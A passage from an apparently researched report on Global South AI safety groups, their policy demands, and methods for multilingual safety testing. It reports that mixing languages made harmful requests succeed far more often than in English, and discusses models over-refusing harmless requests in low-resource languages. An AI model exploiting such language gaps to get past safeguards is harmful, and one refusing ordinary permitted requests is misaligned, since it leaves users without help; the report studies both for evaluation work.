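More than 1,000 people applied to work on the second edition of the index. The center also planned a free online course for 200 people and received over 1,000 registrations. Far more people want to do this kind of work than there are places for. Both the jobs and the course were in policy, however, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many people could test a model for dangerous capabilities.

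Segun, who led the paper on an African agenda for AI safety, and six of the co-authors work at the center. The center and the University of Cape Town have since set up an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. The hub covers whether AI systems work reliably and whether attackers can interfere with them, but one of its main projects so far is a register of AI harms to women and girls, which its staff are compiling with community organisations.

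Research ICT Africa is an older policy institute that studies digital technology and inequality in Africa. After the Delhi summit, it examined the summit's voluntary initiatives and what countries in the Global South could take forward from them. Such a group can do this kind of analysis without access to any model. One of its researchers, Scott Timcke, also helped write the African agenda.

### Asia

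Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group that Urvashi Aneja founded and directs, studies how AI affects ordinary people in sectors such as health and the courts. It hosted a workshop on "small AI" with the British consultancy Careful Industries to map how people in India and elsewhere use more modest systems and what risks they have seen. At the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, Balaraman Ravindran heads the Centre for Responsible AI, which has technical expertise that most rights groups lack. Both organisations helped found the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI.

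The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi works on law and policy. Its *Exploring AISIs for the Global South* compares existing and planned AI safety institutes in 11 jurisdictions, including Brazil, China, India and Kenya, to draw lessons for Southern governments that want to open one. The comparison is useful because a ministry in Accra or Dhaka could save a lot of time by knowing how other institutes divided up the work.

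The centre also runs MAP-AI (Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance) with the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors. MAP-AI has no members of its own. It paid for four dozen academics and civil-society experts from the Global Majority to travel to the Delhi summit and held two full days of discussions, according to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026*. These experts may have been heard by policymakers, regulators, diplomats and company staff, who came to the main event on 17 February, according to the Global Network Initiative's *On the eve of the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). But this was a satellite event, and governments and companies negotiated elsewhere.

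AI Safety Asia is closer to the technical side of the field. It is listed as a contributor to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), along with India's IT ministry, the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Center for AI Safety in the United States. A list of research priorities helps set the field's agenda, so contributing to one offers more opportunity for influence than joining most panels. The list of contributors doesn't show whether AI Safety Asia or the Indian ministry changed anything in the text.

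The ASEAN AI Safety Network is a project of Southeast Asian governments, so it is more like the safety institutes than like civil society groups. ASEAN, the governments' regional association, had already issued guides on AI governance, including one on generative AI. The guides recommend policies but are not binding.

### Latin America

The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) is a founding partner of the Global South Network, where it leads work on how to evaluate AI systems. Another member, Derechos Digitales, is a non-profit that has promoted digital rights across Latin America since 2005. Its publication *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights and Social Justice* (2024) grew out of a workshop with four other organisations on what a better future with AI might look like from Latin America.

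A few smaller groups, such as the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, introduce students to technical research on advanced AI. They mainly train people, who may then take jobs in another country. This makes the groups hard to assess and is another reason a proper count of researchers by place of work would be valuable.

Brazil is also home to a founder of the Global South Alliance, a digital rights coalition. Aapti Institute in India, Data Privacy Brasil and the African group Paradigm Initiative formed it in 2022, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *The Global South Alliance welcomes 13 new members*. The 13 new members brought the alliance to 26 organisations and include groups in Burundi, Cameroon, Gambia, Nepal and Paraguay, countries that rarely appear in discussions of frontier AI. The new members have few obligations beyond a monthly online meeting. AI is only part of what the alliance's members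 work on, so they should not all be counted as safety organisations.

### Catastrophic risk, rights and development

These organisations were set up to address different concerns. ILINA and AI Safety South Africa start from the possibility that advanced AI will do enormous damage. Derechos Digitales and the Centre for Communication Governance start from law and rights, and much of their work does not depend on further progress in AI. Digital Futures Lab and Research ICT Africa are closer to development policy, and ask whether a technology helps poor people and who bears the consequences when it fails.

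The difference affects whose concerns are heard. Someone who has studied AI-assisted biological attacks can point to the part of a company's safety framework that should change. A researcher who keeps a register of harms to women usually has to persuade the company first that its framework should cover such harms. But rights and development groups are older and more numerous, and they know the officials and communities in their own countries.

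Some work crosses this divide. Segun and colleagues brought researchers from the Global Center and Research ICT Africa together with Abungu and others who write about highly capable AI. They organised their account of African risks under the three headings of the 2025 International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Surveillance and election deepfakes fit fairly easily under malicious use. This is a sensible way to make local evidence easier to understand for people who already think in those categories, although it does not change the categories.

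### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is the most ambitious attempt to bring such groups together. It began on 20 February 2026 in an hour-long session at the Delhi summit, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Its five founding organisations are Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio and International Innovation Corps.

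Aneja made the case for it at the launch. Companies and governments are quickly introducing AI into health care, education and courts in countries with weak institutions, and many of those countries are unlikely to have their own safety institute soon. Civil-society groups work close to where people use the systems, so they can notice risks that a laboratory test would miss. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi. A pregnant woman whose waters have broken needs to get to a clinic, but the local phrase for this translates literally into English as "I have thrown away water". A health chatbot that relies on the translation could miss the emergency.

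Aneja announced five projects for the first year.

1. Benchmarks (standard tests) for AI in several languages, with the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya.
2. A classification of gender-related harms, with the Gender and Digital Hub and the Global Center, as the basis for a database of incidents.
3. Work on procurement, so that the results of tests can influence which systems governments buy.
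4. Better methods of evaluation, with ITS Rio, including a study of how AI affects labour markets in the Global South.
5. Tests of whether current AI tools give doctors and other health workers what they need.

The hypothetical doctors in northern Nigeria with a file of bad drug advice in Hausa would have fit well in the first project or the last. The procurement project may matter most in the long run. Most Southern governments have little influence over what a frontier company tests before a release, but they do buy software and can refuse a product that fails a test. Their contracts may not be large enough for OpenAI or Google to care.

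The Global Center on AI Governance lists 15 member organisations and describes the network as led by civil society. Ten of the members are Derechos Digitales, Karya, the Gender and Digital Hub, Khazanah Research Institute, the Masakhane African Languages Hub, the Collective Intelligence Project, the University of Pretoria's AI Initiative, AI Commons, ROOST and Cognizant AI Lab. None of the 15 is known mainly for work on catastrophic risk. ILINA, AI Safety South Africa and AI Safety Asia are not members, so the network represents only some of the Southern organisations that work on AI safety.

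The network's independence will also need watching. Cognizant is an American technology company. Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme behind the summit, said his team had discussed the idea with Aneja months earlier, and he promised support. Aneja planned to give India's safety institute a place on the steering committee. None of this is improper, and government backing can help a young network gain access more easily. But Aneja also promised an "independent evidence base", which would be less valuable if members hesitated to publish an unflattering finding about an Indian public service.

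At the launch, Thigo called the network "timely but also late". He said that Southern researchers lacked computing power, tests that suit their languages and cultures, and people trained in red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). He also objected that a handful of institutions decide which risks anyone measures. His suggestions included regional branches, an annual red-teaming exercise and a Global South AI safety report with "an expansive definition of what safety is".

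Three months later the network announced such a report, the Global South AI Safety Report. The first edition should appear before the AI summit in Switzerland in 2027, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026). Its chairs are Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate, who both have a background in language technology. The report is meant to describe how AI is spreading in the Global South, classify the harms that arise in particular settings, and identify gaps in existing safety frameworks. It is also meant to set out what institutions and tools countries need, and its findings are meant for use in campaigns. By May 2026 the network had also made a submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

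This is a good time for another assessment, because it can take up the topics that Bengio and colleagues dropped from the International AI Safety Report. But officials may come to treat that report as the science and the new one as the view from the South. The network could reduce this risk by including tests that anyone can repeat, and by also covering catastrophic dangers where there is Southern evidence about them, such as evidence that safeguards fail in less common languages.

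### Ravindran's warning about duplicate networks

At the launch, Ravindran complained that there were "just too many of these initiatives". He had learned of a network for capacity-building in Africa, a new one on AI safety in China that none of his colleagues seemed to have heard of, and a UN network of capacity-building institutes that had met that same morning. He asked how many networks a funder such as the Gates Foundation would want to pay for, and he feared that each would seek its own small share of the money.

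Some of these networks share members. IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South* lists the members of another coalition, the Global Digital Justice Forum. They include Derechos Digitales, which is also in the Global South Network, and Data Privacy Brasil and Tech Global Institute, which are also in the Global South Alliance. Each membership takes up some of a small organisation's staff time. Adding up the members of all the networks would count several groups twice.

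But the memberships overlap less than Ravindran's complaint might suggest. None of the alliance's three founders or 13 newest members is among the 15 organisations in the Global South Network. A merger would therefore combine groups that mostly do different work, and a digital-rights group in Burundi might be overlooked.

Ravindran wanted the networks to coordinate but did not propose a merger. He hoped that the Global South Network could become a single node in the international network of safety institutes, representing people who otherwise have no institute there. He also suggested choosing joint projects that require people in several countries to work together, rather than ones that address problems each country would solve anyway. The multilingual benchmarks might qualify for languages that cross borders, such as Swahili or Hausa, but a study of one country's hospitals probably would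 not, even if it were useful to that country.

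## What they ask of frontier AI companies

The coalitions agree that a few companies should answer to people outside them, but they ask for different things. Southern governments have another priority, development, which the Group of 77 put first in Geneva. A company that claims to have consulted "the Global South" should therefore explain whom it asked, because a safety researcher in Cape Town, a digital-rights group in Brazil and a ministry in Delhi would probably make different requests.

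### The five-point African agenda

Segun and colleagues offer a plan for a whole continent, with five points.

1. Governments should base AI rules on human rights, with strong legal safeguards and a say for the communities affected.
2. Africa should have its own AI safety institute. It would test models built on the continent, study regional risks and argue for African priorities abroad. It should also try to get enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
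3. Schools, universities and free online courses should teach people what AI is and how it can go wrong.
4. An early warning system should detect deepfakes and coordinated disinformation as they spread on social media, messaging apps and radio, with benchmarks for 25 or more African languages.
5. The African Union should hold a yearly forum on AI safety and security for its 55 member states, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

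Very little of the plan is addressed to AI companies. It is aimed at policymakers, schools and researchers, and mentions the private sector mainly as a source of money. The exception is that one of the forum's six functions is to bargain as a bloc with foreign technology companies for better terms and "enhanced security safeguards for African users". Fifty-five governments might have bargaining power that a small government almost entirely lacks alone, but only if they stayed united. Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company, announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya in 2024, and Kenya's government may not want to risk it in a joint dispute over safeguards.

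The language benchmarks that Segun and colleagues describe would measure how well the warning system works, for example whether it recognises incitement in Oromo. They would not test whether a frontier model gives dangerous answers in Oromo, although the open datasets the project would produce could help with both. Someone would also have to choose the 25 languages from the roughly 2,000 spoken in Africa. The paper warns that if companies favour the commercially promising languages, they will create a new hierarchy among them. A list of 25 could do the same unless its compilers give some weight to people who speak no other language.

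The warning system could also do harm. The same paper cites a report that Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's systems to delete posts it considered inappropriate or hostile. A tool that flags inflammatory messages in real time would be very useful to such a government, and Segun and colleagues include the authorities among its intended users. Its developers will need to decide early who operates it and who sees the alerts.

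### Extraction, responsibility and public compute

The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two coalitions of digital-rights groups, sent the UN a different list. Their *Joint statement* (2026), dated 3 July, makes five demands. They argue that a handful of US and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while the South supplies underpaid labour to train models, as well as minerals, land, energy and water. CIPESA (2026), an East and Southern African policy group that belongs to the alliance, published the full text.

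- **End "AI extractivism".** Developers should follow the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a harm is no excuse for ignoring it. They should also respect a global minimum standard for decent work.
- **Apply "common but differentiated responsibilities".** This principle comes from climate treaties: every country shares the problem, but the countries that did most to cause it owe more. For AI, it would mean global commitments to pay for infrastructure and models that people in the South run themselves.
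- **End corporate impunity.** Governments should halt the sale and use of systems such as remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons. They should also adopt a proposed UN treaty that would hold transnational corporations accountable for abuses in their supply chains.
- **Share control of data.** Countries should be able to set their own development priorities when data crosses borders, and communities should have a say in how others reuse their data.
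- **Build public compute.** A "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European governments share, would link research centres through a central hub and give researchers from developing countries access.

Most safety frameworks leave out these subjects, which is a good reason to raise them. But companies could not grant most of the demands, because a company like Google cannot rewrite trade law or divide responsibility between states. The coalitions therefore depend on governments, and the two most important ones take very different approaches. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that the White House was pursuing deregulation to keep America's lead, while China's government presented a vision of global collaboration and shared benefits. Companies could act soonest on the demand about the people who label data and rate answers, but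 the statement sets no wage or limit on hours that an outsider could check.

The Global South Alliance is more specific in *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which asks for stronger ways to hold major technology corporations accountable and for robust labour protections. According to CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process*, the alliance also wants governments to agree on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights and democracy. A company can obey a red line more easily than it can end extractivism, because it can check whether it has crossed the line.

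### A halt to frontier AI

On 29 September 2026 another group, made up of more than 60 civil society organisations and experts, demanded that frontier AI stop altogether (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group that signed the call, published the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). IFEX is an international network of free-expression groups.

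The signatories want governments to ban the development, financing and sale of frontier models immediately and to start negotiating a binding international agreement. They want companies to stop developing, deploying and selling the models, and investors to pause their funding. The moratorium would last until five conditions are met.

1. Independent assessors check advanced models before release against internationally agreed safety and human rights standards. To be certified, a model must have effective containment and shutdown mechanisms.
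2. Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents, identified risks, failed tests and what they did about them.
3. Companies identify and prevent human rights and environmental harms throughout their supply chains, and both they and their executives face civil and criminal liability.
4. Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including systems that improve themselves faster than people can contain them.
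5. Governments impose strict controls on AI in critical sectors, including health and finance.

The conditions are more practical than the main demand. A company could meet the disclosure condition next month without any new law. Certification would take much longer because governments would first have to agree on the standards. The ban on uncontrollable capabilities is even harder to comply with, because failing to find a capability in a model does not prove that the model lacks it.

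The moratorium's scope is vague. It covers "advanced or autonomous AI models" that could cause severe or widespread harm, but sets no threshold for capability or computing power. Read literally, the demand that companies stop deployment would require them to switch off chatbots that nurses and teachers already use. The signatories may not have intended this, since their demand on governments mentions development, financing and sale but not deployment.

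The moratorium that the two coalitions proposed in July would barely overlap with the September one. Segun and colleagues report that Ugandan police credit facial-recognition cameras with helping them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects, and that activists there worry about how the police use the cameras. The July moratorium would cover such cameras, but the September one probably would not, because recognising a face does not require a frontier model.

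### One binding agreement or several linked initiatives

Three days after the call for a moratorium, 80 organisations and individuals proposed a more gradual approach in MAP-AI's open letter *Centering human rights in AI governance* (2026). They want governments to base AI rules on international human rights law and write them through open, democratic processes. They also want leading companies to adopt, or apply more fully, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and the Global Network Initiative's principles. The signatories prefer several initiatives that fit together to "a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator". The UN's scientific panel and Dialogue would build agreement on a baseline, and the AI summits would raise money and hold participants to their promises.

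| Text | What a frontier company would have to do | International arrangement | New frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| African agenda, 2025 | Negotiate safeguards with African governments as a group | A permanent African Union forum | No halt |
| Joint statement, July 2026 | Stop selling certain high-risk systems and meet a minimum standard for work | A UN treaty on transnational corporations | Precaution, but no general halt |
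| Moratorium statement, September 2026 | Stop developing, deploying and selling frontier models | A binding agreement on frontier AI | A halt until the five conditions are met |
| MAP-AI letter, October 2026 | Apply existing human rights standards for business | Several linked initiatives | No halt |

The case for a binding agreement rests largely on companies' record on voluntary promises. The moratorium's signatories complain that companies resume accelerating after each warning while governments discuss future rules. They point out that the law is much stricter on medicines, aviation and some weapons. The Seoul commitments partly support their complaint, because well after the deadline METR could still find no safety framework from six of the companies that signed. Competition strengthens the case. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival, and a country that acts alone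 may lose the industry, so both have more reason to accept a rule that applies to everyone.

The case for several initiatives is that treaties are slow and governments can weaken them until they require little. Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* (2024) criticised both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty for their many exceptions, including broad ones for national security. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian group, joined more than 200 prominent people and organisations in an earlier appeal for a binding agreement to be in operation by the end of 2026 (*MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check 'Unprecedented Dangers'*). That deadline is now weeks away, and no such agreement is in sight. Smaller initiatives can begin without waiting for the United States and China. MAP-AI's signatories also worry that hurried rules would suit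 the companies or give governments powers that they would abuse.

The gradual approach is weak because companies can accept standards and then change little. Access Now noted in 2024 that many of the largest AI developers had already committed to the UN Guiding Principles. For those companies, MAP-AI's main request is to honor that existing commitment, so the letter would have been stronger if it had specified how to check whether they had done so.

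The two positions differ less on legal form than they appear to. MAP-AI's signatories support AI laws and object only to putting everything into one treaty under one regulator. The moratorium's signatories want a binding agreement and independent regulators, but do not ask for a single world authority. A narrow treaty on self-improving systems could be one of MAP-AI's linked initiatives.

Their disagreement about timing is harder to settle. A moratorium would stop development while governments write the rules. MAP-AI's signatories want enough time for everyone to take part in writing them, and in practice companies would keep building in the meantime. People who think a catastrophe could happen within two or three years have good reason to prefer the halt, while those who worry more that emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency have good reason to prefer the open process, particularly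 in a country where the government already watches its critics.

Groups also disagree about whether companies should take part in governance discussions. In its submission to the UN's Global Digital Compact, the Global Digital Justice Forum urged the UN to reject the "equal footing" model, in which companies take part as equals of governments and civil society, and blamed it for entrenching corporate power. The Global Network Initiative, one of MAP-AI's two organisers, has technology companies among its members and benefits when more companies adopt its principles. But MAP-AI's letter also warns against companies capturing the rules, and calls for deep involvement by independent outsiders to prevent this.

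### Who stands behind each text

The totals are hard to compare because they count different things. The July joint statement comes from two coalitions with 45 and 26 member organisations, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). At least two groups belong to both, so the statement represents at most 69 organisations, all from the Global South. But a coalition can issue a statement without every member approving each line.

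The moratorium's "60+" supporters and the 80 (later 84) signatories of MAP-AI's letter include both organisations and individual experts. The moratorium's supporters come from around the world, so a Nigerian group's help in publicising it does not make it a Southern demand. Most of MAP-AI's signatories are from the Global Majority. The totals don't show how many signatories come from Africa, Asia or Latin America, so they can't support a claim that one region wants a halt and another does not.

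Despite their different demands, the groups also work together. In May 2026 the two organisations that run MAP-AI wrote a joint submission to the UN with Access Now, Data Privacy Brasil, Derechos Digitales and others (Global Partners Digital, 2026). After the Geneva meeting, MAP-AI, the forum, the alliance and two other coalitions made joint recommendations in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They mostly called for future Dialogues to be rights-based and inclusive, which is easier to agree on than whether OpenAI should stop training models.

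### Company staff and Western evaluators

Some people inside the companies and some who test their models want similar things. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares MAP-AI's letter with three others from the same year.

- "Pacing the Frontier" (July) asks the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures from staff at leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pielemeier puts the total at 1,386.
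- "Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators" (September) comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations, and has more than 200 signatures.
- "Trust Needs Evidence" (October) sets out principles for independent evaluation. Researchers at two American think tanks, Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote it, and 141 people signed, including academics, company staff and officials.

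All four letters respond at least partly to the acceleration of AI development and treat independent oversight as essential. Company staff and MAP-AI's signatories blame competition for this acceleration. MAP-AI's letter and the two on evaluation also call for shared standards, while "Pacing the Frontier" focuses on gaining time.

"Pacing the Frontier" and MAP-AI's letter differ more on who should be in charge. "Pacing the Frontier" is addressed only to the US government, so if that government agreed, the ability to slow AI would rest with officials who do not answer to anyone in Bangladesh or Bolivia. MAP-AI's letter is addressed to governments, companies and the UN. It adds that the AI race is widening existing inequalities and outpacing regulators, which matters most in countries with few regulators.

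Pielemeier found that relatively few people had signed more than one of the letters, which he sees as a sign of poor coordination. That is only partly fair, because "Pacing the Frontier" was for employees of frontier companies, so a law professor in Nairobi could not have signed it. The low overlap among the other three is more worrying, since all three have signatories from universities and civil society. Evaluators negotiating for access to a company's models would benefit from knowing people who can tell them which failures to look for in Hausa or Quechua.

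The comparison also leaves out the moratorium statement and the joint statement from July. Including them would have made the field look more divided, because their demands go well beyond better oversight. Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative, which helped to produce one of the letters he compares.

### Do present harms and catastrophic risk compete?

Many rights groups used to think that concern about "existential" risks, those that threaten humanity as a whole, distracted from existing harms. Access Now argued in 2024 that organisations focused on these risks were drawing attention away from surveillance, discrimination and online abuse. It dismissed the dangers as "science fiction risks that will never materialize" and thought the distraction suited companies that wanted to avoid regulation. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* similarly complained that interest in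 large language models had moved the debate from real harm to the industry's own story about threats to humanity.

By autumn 2026 several groups were making both arguments. The moratorium's signatories cite experts' warnings of an existential threat alongside mass fraud, surveillance, misinformation and the loss of entry-level jobs. MAP-AI's signatories write that the new concerns should "reinforce, rather than displace" concern about harms that others have documented for years. In the United States, Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) quotes the group's director, Evan Greer, who says people can't trust the industry to regulate itself but should believe its warnings about danger. She wants strict rules to hold companies accountable for the harm they have already done and to prevent more.

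Part of this change is probably tactical. Company leaders had just called for a pause, and campaigners who had wanted regulation for years could now quote them. The moratorium's signatories describe the leaders' call as "a significant admission". But it has also become harder to defend the prediction that catastrophic risks will never materialise, now that more than a thousand people who work at these companies want a way to slow down. These employees could be wrong or overstating what their products can do, but neither possibility justifies ruling out catastrophic risks.

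The argument about limited attention holds up better, although it depends on what people are competing for. They do compete for evaluators' time, research money and space in official reports. Bengio and colleagues had sensible reasons for dropping bias and privacy from the International AI Safety Report, but those topics still lost space. People need not compete over the law, because someone investigating bank fraud in Accra and someone worried about an AI system escaping control both want companies to disclose serious incidents, give outside assessors access and face liability.

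Remote risks can also be neglected. Segun and colleagues divide AI risks into immediate and remote ones, and fear that governments preoccupied with technical dangers will overlook jobs and inequality. But their paper covers remote risks only briefly. Its passage on "loss of control" is about drones, mercenaries and terrorist groups that might hijack military systems, and it does not discuss an AI system acting against its makers. An African safety institute that adopted this agenda might have nobody working on that risk.

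The remedies can also conflict. A worldwide halt would freeze frontier models while they still serve most African languages badly. It would also stop the proposed "CERN for AI" from training a frontier model, though not from doing research on smaller ones. Someone who takes the catastrophic risks seriously might accept those losses, but they would fall partly on people who have benefited little from AI so far.

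### Turning a demand into three questions

A company can publicly welcome the African agenda's demand for "enhanced security safeguards for African users" without acting on it. A group that wanted a substantive answer could ask these questions instead.

1. In each of 25 named African languages, what percentage of a fixed set of dangerous requests did your latest model refuse, and what was the percentage for the same requests in English?
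2. Over the past year, how many accounts did you close for fraud or election manipulation aimed at each African country, and how long did the abuse typically last before you closed them?
3. For each of the 25 languages, how many of your trained reviewers can read a user's safety complaint, and how long does a typical complaint wait compared with one in English?

A company could answer the question about refusals by running a test, and the other two from its own records. OpenAI has already published something close to an answer on account closures. Segun and colleagues cite its February 2025 report, which described banning accounts that a self-described youth organisation had used to write comments about Ghana's presidential election. A yearly total would be more useful than this single case, though a low total could mean either that there was little abuse or that the company missed most of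 it. If the company had no reviewers who read Hausa, a low figure for Nigeria would be weak evidence that there was little abuse there.

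## Producing safety evidence in local languages and settings

Researchers can put the same dangerous requests to a model in Hausa and in English and count the harmful answers, without waiting for the company to report how often the model refuses such requests in Hausa. People who speak the language and know the setting can do this better than a laboratory in California, and it is probably the most useful contribution that researchers in the Global South can make to AI safety.

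Safety tests in English miss many failures because companies teach models to behave safely mostly in English. In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) write that safety training and testing still target English and a few other well-resourced languages, on the often mistaken assumption that good behaviour carries over to other languages. They cite experiments in which researchers corrected a fact in a model in English, but the correction often did not carry over to languages such as Hindi, Tamil and Kannada.

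Some failures are unrelated to whether a model refuses a request. Rachel Sibande gave an example from Malawi at the launch of the Global South Network, according to Digital Watch's transcript. A health chatbot that takes a pregnant woman's message about her waters breaking to mean "I have thrown away water" might reply with advice about household water. A filter for harmful content would let that reply through because nothing in it is offensive or illegal. An English test would not catch the problem, because the model probably knows what "my waters have broken" means. A translated version of that test might also miss it if the translator chose a clinical phrase that mothers do not use.

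To find this failure, a tester has to ask midwives how women report the event, send the chatbot those messages and check whether each answer advises the woman to seek care. Sibande gave no failure rate, and a good current model may well interpret the phrase correctly, but only a tester who knows the phrase can check.

### Choosing the harm with local experts

A team that chooses which harms to test for without local experts usually relies on an AI company's usage policy or an American benchmark, so its test misses any harms they leave out. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), from India's IT ministry, covers subjects that such lists omit, including caste and fraud against Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. It also counts it as a failure when a model refuses a harmless question, such as how to enrol in Aadhaar. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on a test made up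 only of harmful requests, but it would be useless to a first-time user in a village.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from questions that 155 professionals in six African countries had written for a project led by Google. The professionals included health workers, teachers, religious leaders, bankers and lawyers. GPT-5 turned each question into rules for how a chatbot should behave, and two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke those rules. A Ugandan nurse may therefore have chosen the subject without having any say in what counted as a bad answer. Showing her a sample of the rules would have been an easy way to fix this.

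*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) defines ten categories of harm, drawn from company policies, an English benchmark, meetings with two African governance experts and the African agenda for AI safety. One category, ethical and moral risk, came only from the African agenda. It covers manipulation and deception that may be legal, and no model scored above 0.17 out of 1 at recognising it. The models may lack the concept, or the category may be too hard to distinguish from fraud and propaganda, which have their own categories.

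### Writing the prompts

Translating an existing English test is quick and gives every language the same questions, but it also introduces errors that can look like findings about the model. The international network of AI safety institutes found such an error when it tested two models in ten languages in early 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Cantonese prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of a T. S. Eliot poem. The Canadian team judged the answers under Canadian law, where that copyright had expired, so a helpful answer was harmless.

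Machine translation can also remove whole languages from a benchmark. Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate and kept only the items that passed an automatic quality check. Almost all the Tumbuka items failed, so the language was excluded. Nyanja fell from 144 test items to 39, and Igbo from 388 to 98. Tumbuka and Nyanja are both languages of Malawi, Sibande's country. The filter was sensible, but it means the benchmark has the least coverage of the languages that machines handle worst, which are probably also the ones in which chatbots are most likely to fail.

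Native speakers make better translators, but their work also needs checking. For *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), researchers with regional expertise wrote 500 prompts in English, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages, preserving the intent rather than the wording. Reviewers checked 720 of the 6,000 translated prompts and replaced 28. If the unchecked prompts were of similar quality, about 200 faulty ones remained in the test.

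The better method is to write prompts in the local language from the start. *LSR* (2026) does this for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers, using phrasing a native speaker might naturally choose. A team can still compare languages by translating the prompts into English afterwards. Any awkward phrasing then ends up in the English version, where the model handles it best.

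Users also mix languages. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Languages Hub pointed out at the same launch that people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak very different Kiswahili, and that young people in Nairobi often speak Sheng, which blends it with English. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% when the same requests mixed languages, with rates above 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. The experiment used older models, so its figures are no guide to current ones, but they are a good reason to include mixed speech in safety tests. A reassuring result in textbook Kiswahili could be misleading, because few people in Nairobi type that way.

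Prompts that mix languages should form a separate set. In the institutes' test, English names accidentally left in translated prompts made it harder to tell what the prompts were measuring. A Kenyan team could run one set in English, one in Kiswahili and one in everyday mixed language, and report a failure rate for each.

### Recruiting, paying and checking annotators

Annotators label prompts as safe or unsafe and judge the model's answers. Azime and colleagues recruited three native speakers for each of their ten African languages, all living in the country concerned, and a coordinator for each language. Most of the annotators had a background in linguistics, translation or education. They signed contracts and did trial tasks. Because the material included hate speech and self-harm, they could take breaks and had access to support. The paper reports that they were paid more than the average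 daily wage in each country but doesn't give the amounts. Publishing them would be worthwhile, since low pay for content moderators in Kenya is already a grievance.

Linguists can judge whether a Hausa sentence is natural, but they may not be able to judge whether a drug dose is dangerous. A midwife would be a better judge of Sibande's case than a translator. The ideal team includes both language and medical experts, which costs more.

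The more common problem is having too few annotators. Abdullahi and colleagues had four volunteers, one each for Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa, who each checked 20 items. Their judgments set the quality threshold for all the other languages. Because each language had only one annotator, the team could not check whether a second would have agreed.

The usual measure of agreement between annotators is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of answers safe. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 82% of the answers, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is much weaker agreement than the 90% figure suggests.

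Low agreement between annotators may mean vague instructions, careless work or a truly borderline case. Very high agreement can also indicate a problem. Azime and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.985 for safe and unsafe labels, and a perfect 1.000 in four languages. They calculated these figures after asking annotators in languages with lower agreement to recheck their work, without telling them which items were in dispute. The prompts were also easy to tell apart, because the language model Grok 3 was instructed to make half of them harmless and half "highly dangerous or illegal". Real users ask many questions that fall in between. Teams should therefore publish their agreement scores from before and after any recheck, and include some borderline cases in the test.

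Annotators should also work without knowing which model they are judging. In the institutes' test, they could see the model's identity and an automatic judge's verdict, and the Japanese team recommended hiding both next time. Annotators in different countries also differed in strictness. In one case, the English and French answers had similar content, but only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers. The rest, less than a fifth, may reflect differences between annotators.

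### Running the models and scoring the answers

A perfect refusal rate can be misleading evidence that a model is safe. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that an untuned model refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa. However, an automatic judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the model also failed to help with 74.4% of harmless requests. It seemed safe because its Hausa was too poor to give useful answers to either kind of request.

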